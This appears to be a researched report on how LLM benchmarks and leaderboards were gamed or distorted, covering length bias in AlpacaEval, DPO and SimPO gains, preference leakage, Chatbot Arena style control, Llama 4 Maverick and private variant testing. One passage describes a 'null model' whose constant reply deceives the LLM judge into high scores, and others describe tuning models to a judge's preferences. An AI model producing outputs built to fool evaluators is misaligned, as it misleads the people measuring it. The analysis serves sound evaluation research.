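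For version 2, the maintainers spent weeks manually checking the tests for inconsistent examples and stopping rules that cut answers off too early. Answer length still seemed to affect scores. Chat versions of some models scored considerably lower on MATH than the pretrained models they came from, and after reading the outputs, Hugging Face suspected that chat tuning had made the models "exceedingly verbose". MATH accepts answers only in a specific format, so a model might solve a problem but fail to give the result in that format. Chat tuning might also have made the models worse at mathematics. Hugging Face did not extract the final result from each long answer and mark it separately, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

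### March 2025

Fourrier had expected to replace the tests again, and said in the 2024 interview that she was already working on the next version. She predicted that models would soon do very well on IFEval and that GPQA would eventually become contaminated. She hoped to add tests of coding and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

Hugging Face stopped accepting models for the Open LLM Leaderboard on 13 March 2025. Fourrier's farewell post was titled "It's been a wild ride, folks". According to Kearns, the maintainers said the leaderboard was becoming obsolete because models were improving at reasoning and at acting as agents, neither of which its six tests assessed. The next day burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended other rankings, starting with Chatbot Arena and including a separate leaderboard for agents.

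By then version 2 had evaluated 4,576 models. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, which lists the leaderboard among its archived projects, puts the total since 2023 at more than 11,000. The results remained in use after the leaderboard closed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) included it in its analysis of benchmarks because it had been one of the most widely cited and influential.

It is unclear whether merges had returned to the top of the leaderboard by the time it closed. A user commenting on burtenshaw's post wrote that independent developers, not the companies that provided the original models, held the highest places, but he did not say whether the leading models were merges or ordinary fine-tunes. He was also not a neutral observer, since he was angry about the closure and said that one of his own models had been the best based on Mistral 7B.

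The new tests did not remove the advantage of submitting many variants. If all 4,576 models had been equally good and their scores had varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, as in the earlier example of 100 merges, the best would have been expected to score about 1.8 points above the average. That is far less than the 6.35-point gap between Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B Instruct in the first ranking, but enough to decide the order of several close variants of the same strong model.

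## July 2024 to 2026: how much of the DPO gain remains at equal length

Measuring how much DPO contributed to a model's score requires testing the same model before and after DPO with answer length held roughly constant, because a corrected score for the finished model alone does not show the difference. Zhengyu Hu and colleagues ran this test on Tülu 2 in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, and more than half of the gain remained.

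### Tülu 2 against answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues changed the baseline rather than correcting the judge's verdicts afterwards. They had GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge, answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions five more times, first in up to 200 words, then in 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. Their test, AdapAlpaca, compares each of a model's answers with the baseline answer from the same range. A 150-word answer is therefore compared with one of at most 200 words, while GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 average 364 words.

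The table gives raw win rates in percent and average lengths in words. Each pair of figures is before and after DPO.

| Tülu 2 size | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Gain (points) | AdapAlpaca | Gain (points) | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60 and 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 and 9.04 | 3.20 | 204 and 283 |
| 13B | 4.35 and 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 and 13.17 | 5.10 | 193 and 277 |
| 70B | 7.34 and 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 and 17.90 | 6.96 | 184 and 267 |

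Averaged over the three sizes, the gain shrank from 6.5 points to 5.1, so 78 percent of it remained. A win rate near 10 percent over 805 instructions has a standard error of about one point, so the reduction at any one size could be chance, but the reduction was about 1.4 or 1.5 points at all three sizes.

Measuring in percentage points makes the remaining gain look larger than it is, because AdapAlpaca's shorter baseline answers are easier to beat and every model starts from a higher score. At 7B, DPO multiplied the win rate by 2.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 1.5 on AdapAlpaca. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a fairer scale by converting a win rate $p$ into a reward gap between the model and the baseline, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, DPO improved the 7B model by 0.89 against the standard baseline and by 0.47 against answers of similar length, so 53 percent of the gain remained. At 13B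 and 70B, 56 and 67 percent remained.

These percentages are probably too low, because the length ranges are wide. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 146 words in the lowest range, which ends at 200 words, and 355 in the next. If DPO lengthens a Tülu answer from 190 to 210 words, the GPT-4 Turbo answer it is compared with becomes more than twice as long. The longer GPT-4 Turbo answers are also much stronger. They win 47 percent of comparisons with the model's standard answers, while the shorter ones win 21 percent. DPO raised Tülu 2's average length from about 200 words to about 280, so many of its answers probably moved out of the lowest range.

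### Padding or content?

Some of the gain that disappears at equal length may have been deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. Hu and colleagues make this argument by splitting the quality that a judge $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. It is measured by conditional entropy, which rises as the answer adds more information that the instruction does not already imply.

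They tested each part while trying to hold the other constant. Pasting GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times added length but no information, and lowered the win rate below the 50 percent that a single copy gets. Asking for rambling answers full of unrelated detail, with entropy close to that of the standard answers, lowered it much further. Asking for more or less detail changed the information mass, and the win rate rose and fell with it. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences therefore did not depend on word count alone.

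Across the five sets of baseline answers, the win rate against the standard answers rises with average length, from 21 percent at 146 words to 47 percent at 355, 63 percent at 541 and 71 percent at 708. At 913 words it falls to 67 percent, although the entropy is still rising.

However, entropy does not distinguish information the reader wants from information nobody asked for. In one of the study's examples, the model must decide whether a tweet calling someone an idiot is offensive. One answer discusses context and the nuances of language for well over 500 words, and the other takes about 160. GPT-4 Turbo chose the long answer, while people chose the short one. The long answer had more information mass, but the extra information wasn't needed to answer the question.

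Hu and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and technology professionals to see whether people generally agree with the judge or with the correction. Five of them judged each batch of about 100 answers. Three models wrote the answers using three prompts, which asked for a concise answer, a detailed one, or one that was detailed, relevant and logical (called "thorough" in the table). All figures are win rates in percent.

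| Model and prompt | People, standard baseline | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | GPT-4 Turbo, LC | People, baseline in the same range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, thorough | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
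| Llama 3 70B, thorough | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, thorough | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 |

The raw score is much closer than the LC score to what people chose against the standard baseline. The LC score's larger gap would be expected if people also reward length, because they were comparing answers of very different lengths, while the LC score estimates what the judge would choose at equal length. Hu and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign of an inherent problem in the LC score.

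The last column is a better test because people compared answers from the same length range. For the detailed and thorough prompts, the LC score is 1.5 to 9.5 points below the human win rate in all six cases, so the correction seems to remove something that people value. The concise rows are less informative because a very brief answer is still compared with one of about 146 words. At equal length, GPT-4 Turbo should win about half its comparisons with itself, but its concise answers won only 29.6 percent.

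The best argument for the correction is that it made AlpacaEval's ranking agree slightly better with the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant. If extra length were all useful content, removing its effect should have made the agreement worse. The correction can still lower the score of a model instructed to be thorough by too much, even if it improves the ranking of models that answer in their usual way.

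*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models often used more words than necessary, even when told to be concise. The verbose answers were often less accurate, and the earlier work linked verbosity to signs that a model was uncertain. Some of the length that DPO adds may therefore be hedging or repetition rather than content.

### Labels that lengthen answers

The length correction can also change which training data looks best. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues built preference pairs without a rater. The preferred answer always came from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, and the dispreferred one from the even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They ran DPO on these pairs starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, a successor to Tülu 2, and the resulting model averaged 63.4 over eleven tests. DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data, which had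 cost about $10,000 to rate with GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

They then kept the Qwen answers and had GPT-4o choose the better one in each pair. Its choices matched the size rule 80.5 percent of the time. The model trained on these new labels averaged 62.9 and had similar results on most tests, but its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was lower than the 36.1 reached with the size rule. Its answers there were also about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's labels favoured longer answers, that the model picked up this preference during DPO, and that the length correction then lowered its score.

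Another of their experiments shows that DPO can push such a habit far beyond anything in its training data, even when the preferred and dispreferred answers differ only slightly. Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After they trained it on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the dispreferred one had two, it averaged 81 and turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. If GPT-4o's labels slightly favoured longer answers, DPO could amplify that preference in the same way.

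Length probably does not explain the whole drop in the AlpacaEval score, though. GPT-4o's labels were ahead by a total of 4.3 points on seven of the other tests. Since their overall average was still half a point lower, they must have lost about ten points in total on the remaining four, which include AlpacaEval, the only test that Geng and colleagues single out. By comparison, the length correction had lowered the score of Snorkel AI's best-of-16 entry by 4.9 points, and that entry's answers were 567 characters longer than the baseline's.

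A well-calibrated correction should remove only the wins that came from length, so two models that are equally good at equal length should get the same corrected score. A lower corrected score for the model trained on GPT-4o's labels therefore means either that it learned less from them about what the judge prefers at equal length, or that the correction removed too much. A developer who went by the average would choose the size rule, a choice that depends largely on how one interprets a single corrected score.

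### The same model as rater and judge

Lambert's Interconnects post raises a concern about using GPT-4 as both rater and judge. That concern applies even at equal length, because DPO might have trained the models to produce features other than length that GPT-4 favours.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a general form of this problem. They gave 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained Mistral 7B on each one's answers. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three models that had written the data then judged these "students" against each other. If $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to student $i$, the preference leakage score of a pair is

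$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i) - \mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j) - \mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}{\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)$ is the mean of $\mathrm{WR}(i,i)$ and $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$. Suppose that two students are equally good, and that each wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does. The average is 50, each student gets 10 points more than that from its own teacher, and the leakage score is 20 percent.

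With Mistral 7B students, the leakage score was 23.6 percent when the judges were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. Leakage was large only when Gemini was one of the judges, which suggests that GPT-4o and Llama judged answers in much the same way.

These students had been trained to imitate their teacher's answers. A second experiment, in which the teacher only picked the better of two answers, is more relevant to the DPO models of 2023. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on instruction data written by people, then ran DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o or by Gemini. The average leakage was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for the students that imitated their teacher's answers. It was 7.7 percent on Arena-Hard and 2.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0. If two students are equally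 good, leakage of 2.7 percent means that each wins about 51.4 percent of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 48.6 percent when the other teacher is.

So Lambert's concern was justified, but the effect of shared ratings looks small next to Tülu 2's gains. It could have been larger with the real UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 wrote some of the answers as well as rating them. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) list the average rating of each model whose answers are in the dataset, and GPT-4 comes first. However, when they trained versions of Tülu 2 13B on answers from only the highest-rated, middle or lowest-rated group of these models, learning from the highest-rated group, which included GPT-4, brought hardly any advantage. The three versions scored 47.6, 48.2 and 46.2 respectively on instruction following, a category that includes AlpacaEval.

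The results of Geng and colleagues are further evidence that DPO can produce a large gain with a GPT-4 judge without using a GPT-4 rater. No GPT model wrote or rated the Qwen pairs they built with their size rule, yet DPO on those pairs raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 12.2 to 36.1. DPO on the Tülu 3 pairs, which GPT-4o had rated, raised it to 32.8.

The leakage seems to come mostly from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the imitation-trained students' answers in a neutral style with the same content, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 percent. Neutral formatting lowered it almost as much, to 9.8 percent. When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges scored at or below chance in most tests. A small trained classifier, however, correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82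 percent of the time.

### Changes in tests without a judge

If DPO had only taught models to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, their scores on tests with fixed answers should have stayed the same. Several of Tülu 2's scores barely changed. Ivison and colleagues trained the 13B model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, and every version scored within a point of the SFT model on MMLU, their measure of factual knowledge. The table shows their results with UltraFeedback, with the TruthfulQA prompts removed, beside Geng and colleagues' results for Tülu 3 8B with its own preference data. Each pair of figures gives the scores before and after DPO. The reasoning scores average GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. The coding tests differ between the two columns.

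| Ability | Tülu 2 13B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 55.4 and 55.3 | 66.1 and 69.8 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 and 50.9 | 72.6 and 76.7 |
| Coding | 45.1 and 45.9 | 83.0 and 82.8 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 56.6 and 69.3 | 46.8 and 56.1 |

Tülu 2's largest gain was 12.7 points on TruthfulQA, where two fine-tuned GPT classifiers judged whether each of the model's written answers was true and informative. The three-point gain in reasoning is better evidence of improvement, because software checked those answers against a key.

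Tülu 3 improved more clearly, and its gains in mathematics show that DPO can do more than change a model's style. Its score on the MATH competition problems rose from 31.2 to 42.6, and on GSM8K from 76.0 to 84.2. The size rule produced almost the same scores, 42.6 on MATH and 83.4 on GSM8K, although no one had checked whether the preferred answers were right.

The choice of DPO data affected coding in particular. DPO on answers from Stack Exchange lowered Tülu 2's coding score from 45.1 to 39.6, and DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena's 2024 dataset lowered it to 37.7. Yet the Arena votes raised the instruction-following average from 44.2 to 50.7, almost as much as UltraFeedback did.

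A length-controlled score does not remove this risk. In the same study, Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B for three epochs with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose throughout, but its score on IFEval, the software-checked test of instruction following, peaked halfway through the first epoch, and its GSM8K score peaked at the end of that epoch. They attribute a similar divergence in other runs to GPT-4 having the same preferences as a rater and as a judge. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's ratings, so following them more closely also raised the scores given by the GPT-4 judge. Because these runs used PPO, they do not show when IFEval and GSM8K scores would start to fall under DPO.

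### Judges after GPT-4 Turbo

AlpacaEval's correction uses GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and other judges respond to length differently. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In the table, length bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Formatting bias comes from separate pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and is positive if the judge prefers Markdown.

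| Judge | Length bias | Formatting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The evidence that Claude prefers concise answers is weak. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the length bias can be as high as 0.14, so the results for Claude and GPT-4o are both compatible with no bias. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences for length are too strong to be chance. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expanded answers, so the Gemini judges may have favored its style as well as the extra length.

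Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a different conclusion about the same five judges and 16 others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and only 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B. This is surprisingly low, because the longer answer in an ordinary pair is often more complete, so even an unbiased judge should choose it somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues used a single judging prompt and warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared. Soumik's pairs are better suited to detecting a preference for padding, because the added text contains no new facts, but there are only 50 of them.

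AlpacaEval's regression can partly adapt to a new judge, because a judge that preferred short answers could produce a negative length coefficient. But its stored difficulty values come from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, so anyone using another judge would have to re-estimate them and repeat the comparison with Chatbot Arena.

The regression also has no term for formatting, which affected four of the five judges about as much as length did, or more. Two people who compared 30 of Soumik's formatting pairs chose Markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent.

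If the judge had no length bias, the length correction would underrate a DPO model whose longer answers explained more, because anything the regression attributed to length would be credit for useful content. GPT-4o was nearly neutral towards padding but still favoured longer answers when they were better. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40 percent of its length, and every judge chose the full version in at least 88 percent of cases.

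## June 2024 to 2026: the corrected score becomes a target, and reporting changes

After AlpacaEval started ranking models by length-controlled (LC) win rate, developers of new preference methods used that score to choose settings and began advertising it. By September 2024, an open model with nine billion parameters had an LC win rate of 72.4 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for OpenAI's April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The same model ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes.

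### Small models with GPT-4's score

Meng and colleagues made the model by training Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO, which uses an answer's average log-probability per token as the reward. Two other 2024 projects kept the DPO loss and trained with it over several rounds.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced Storm-7B, made by further training OpenChat 3.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. The model went through three rounds of DPO, with a length penalty in the second and third.

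*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed DICE, which improves a DPO-tuned model without an outside rater. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt and ranks them by its own implicit reward, and the top and bottom answers form a pair for the next round of DPO. At first the top answers averaged 1,031 characters more than the bottom ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty per character from the reward and searched for the penalty that made the average lengths nearly equal.

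Each pair of figures in the table gives the results before and after the new training. A dash means the paper does not list the figure.

| Model and method | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Answer length (characters) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SimPO | 51.1 and 72.4 | 38.1 and 65.9 | 1,571 and 1,833 | 40.8 and 59.1 | 87.4 and 88.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO | 26.0 and 53.7 | 25.3 and 47.5 | 1,920 and 1,777 | 22.3 and 36.5 | 78.5 and 57.4 |
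| OpenChat 3.5 7B, Storm-7B | 17.7 and 50.5 | 12.4 and 50.3 | 1,376 and 2,045 | 13.0 and 20.7 | 72.0 and 65.8 |
| Zephyr-beta 7B, DICE | 12.7 and 20.7 | 10.7 and 20.2 | – | 10.2 and 18.5 | – |
| Llama 3 8B after DPO, DICE | 18.2 and 27.6 | 15.5 and 31.0 | – | 22.3 and 39.1 | – |

The Arena-Hard figures for DICE come from a different judge, Mistral Large, and include a length correction, so they cannot be compared with the other rows. The GSM8K set-ups also differ between papers.

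Storm-7B shows the clearest signs of tuning to the leaderboard. Most of the top models on AlpacaEval 2.0 wrote answers of about 2,000 characters, so Liu and colleagues left out the length penalty in the first round, letting the average answer grow from 1,376 characters to 2,058, and then applied it to keep answers near that length. The finished model's answers averaged 2,045 characters, four fewer than those of the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, and its LC win rate against that baseline was 50.5 percent, roughly even.

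The model was not level on Arena-Hard. After one round of DPO, it scored 22.1 there, with an LC win rate of 29.6. Two more rounds raised the LC win rate by 21 points, but the Arena-Hard score fell to 20.7. Snorkel AI's model from the previous winter had the same Arena-Hard score with an LC win rate of only 26.4. Arena-Hard's prompts are more technical, which puts a 7B model at a disadvantage, but that would not explain why the later rounds brought no gain there.

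Among fixed-answer tests, Storm-7B lost six points on GSM8K and two on MMLU. It gained five on TruthfulQA, but its prompts came from Nectar, which contains TruthfulQA questions, and Liu and colleagues describe filtering the prompts only for overlap with AlpacaEval. They had no human votes, and they list their reliance on GPT-4 in place of human judges as a limitation. The paper's claim to have reached "GPT-4 level" therefore depends on AlpacaEval.

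Liu and colleagues' trial without a length penalty suggests that a model can give long, repetitive answers and still score well after the correction. After three rounds, the model's answers averaged about 5,600 characters and contained what they call meaningless repetition. The correction lowered its win rate from 57.6 percent to 45.5 percent, which was still above Claude 3 Opus's 40.5 percent.

### What SimPO's scores cost

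After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The team retrained Llama 3 8B Instruct at several learning rates to find out why. At the rate used for the released model, the LC win rate on AlpacaEval was 53.7, but the GSM8K score fell from 78.5 to 57.4 and the MMLU score from 61.7 to 54.9. Half that rate gave a lower LC win rate, 44.6, but kept both test scores within two points of the original model's.

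Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss to SimPO lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 41.4 but, in a different set-up, raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have rejected that version.

Gemma 2 did not show this trade-off. Its GSM8K and MMLU scores hardly changed at any learning rate tried, and Meng and colleagues could not explain why the two model families differed. They had used only automatic scores during development, so they submitted the tuned Gemma model to Chatbot Arena as a check. Visitors' votes placed it 25th, compared with 36th for the original, and no other model under ten billion parameters ranked higher. This is good evidence that people preferred the tuned version. But its rank was lower than the 11th place held a few weeks earlier by the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, which it beat by 17 points on AlpacaEval.

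The length correction also put SimPO ahead of DPO in a comparison where their raw win rates were tied. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method on the same improved data, and both versions had a raw win rate of 47.5 percent. DPO's answers averaged 2,000 characters and SimPO's 1,777, and the LC win rates were 48.2 percent for DPO and 53.7 percent for SimPO.

SimPO's length-controlled (LC) win rates are higher than its raw win rates, which Meng and colleagues cite as a sign that it hardly exploits length. That inference is weak, because the correction usually raises the score of any model whose answers are shorter than the baseline's. On one version of Mistral 7B, SimPO doubled the average answer length from 914 characters to 1,868, and the LC win rate was still slightly above the raw one.

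Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0 scores to choose $\beta$ and the share of original UltraFeedback pairs to mix into DICE's training data, and they addressed the risk of tuning to the test. To check the mixing share, they chose it by AlpacaEval and tested it on Arena-Hard, then did the reverse. The same share was best, or tied for best, each time. This makes a lucky fit to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions less likely, although both benchmarks use an LLM judge. DICE's gains did not last into a third round, in which the LC win rate fell from 20.7 to 14.0 for Zephyr-beta and from 27.6 to 20.6 for Llama 3.

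### A constant answer

In October 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* described a "null model" that gave the same reply to every instruction. Its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5 percent, higher than that of any trained model in the comparisons above. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had scored 9.18 in the Tülu 2 comparison.

The reply answered nothing, so the result shows that a text can win the judge's preference without any of the qualities the benchmark is supposed to measure. No length correction could have prevented this, because it assumes that the judge's preference between answers of equal length reflects quality.

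The null model's high score does not show that ordinary DPO entries won in the same way. Its constant reply was designed to deceive the judge, whereas a DPO model's answers respond to the question. Anyone who opened the null model's output file would see the trick at once. The Gemma model's rise on Chatbot Arena also shows that a high LC win rate can come with answers that people like. The study describes its experiments as mainly a proof of concept, but warns that a cheat could use a language model to write replies that are harder to notice. A surprisingly high score is therefore a reason to read the model's answers.

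### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human voters can also favour long or heavily formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for this. By then the site computed its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, as a logistic regression on the votes. Style control adds terms for the difference in style between the two answers:

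$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $f_k$ is one of four features of an answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The coefficient $c_k$ measures how much voters reward feature $k$. The regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together, but the ranking uses only the strengths.

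Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 2 percent, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 33 percent.

LMSYS cites AlpacaEval's correction as a precedent for style control, but AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while style control estimates one for all models. A model whose long answers are unusually useful therefore keeps more of the credit for them under style control, because the shared coefficient reflects how voters treat length in general.

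Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled to standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56 percent of votes between equally strong models, an advantage of about 43 points on the usual Elo scale.

The table gives some of the rank changes. Several models share a rank.

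| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models whose high ranks had puzzled users, fell behind most larger models. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh and Grok-2 mini fell from fifth to 13th. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, even though the formatting coefficients are smaller. When the regression leaves out length, the formatting terms pick up some of its effect, because long answers tend to contain more formatting. The coefficient for lists, for example, rises from 0.031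 to 0.111.

LMSYS acknowledged that the method, like AlpacaEval's, relies on observation and can misclassify useful content, such as step-by-step reasoning, as style. It planned randomized trials to separate the two. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the controls to emoji and emotional tone because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena rating of 1417. The software developer Willison wrote in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this put the model second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He at first overlooked that Meta had credited the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

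The site's operators, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that this version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customized for human preference, and promised to change its own rules. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

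Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions and had optimized this one for chat. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental".

The two versions may have differed in more than style, so length and emoticons may not explain all 30 places. But the episode shows that a developer can tune a model to win people's votes, as others had tuned models to win GPT-4's. It also matters for AlpacaEval, because the main argument for the LC win rate was its close agreement with the Arena's ranking.

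### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They analysed two million battles involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they say their experience of submitting models there prompted the study.

Singh and colleagues' main finding was that companies could privately test several unnamed variants of a model, see how visitors voted, and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

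To measure the advantage, researchers secretly entered the same 8B model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a 32B model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The site's operators, now called Arena, pointed out in their reply that the margins of error overlapped in both cases.

Choosing the higher score gives an advantage even when the margins overlap. If the first copy's margin of about 21 points is a 95 percent interval, its standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high on average. Arena estimated a smaller error, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and stressed that the error shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

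Arena also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised the top score by 100 points, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the variants' quality arbitrarily. The objection is fair, since the paper itself puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

New votes remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from matching voters' tastes. A company that tests models in 27 styles can find the one visitors like best, and that model will keep its lead however many people vote. Arena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The benefit depends on whether voters reward better answers or a more appealing style.

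Arena first responded that it published scores only for publicly released models. This disappointed Willison, who thought the response missed the problem of companies entering dozens of models and disclosing only the best one.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the Arena's data, Google 19.2 percent, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7 percent. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9 percent of its statistics, and that the paper's figure of about 9 percent left out models such as Llama. The two figures differ mostly because the 9 percent covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 percent.

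Arena conversations can help a company train for the test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model several times with the same amount of data but different proportions of Arena conversations. Raising the proportion from zero to 70 percent increased the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result does not show the same gain in human votes. It is still another case of a model improving much more on one benchmark than on other tasks.

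If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. Arena also promised to say publicly that any developer may test several variants, and to show which models it has retired.

### What papers report now

In 2023, Tunstall and colleagues published a raw win rate for Zephyr-beta without answer lengths. By 2024, Meng and colleagues listed the length-controlled and raw win rates, the standard deviation and the average answer length for every method they tried. They also reported answer lengths and margins of error for Arena-Hard, grades from two judges for MT-Bench, and scores on the six tests of the original Open LLM Leaderboard.

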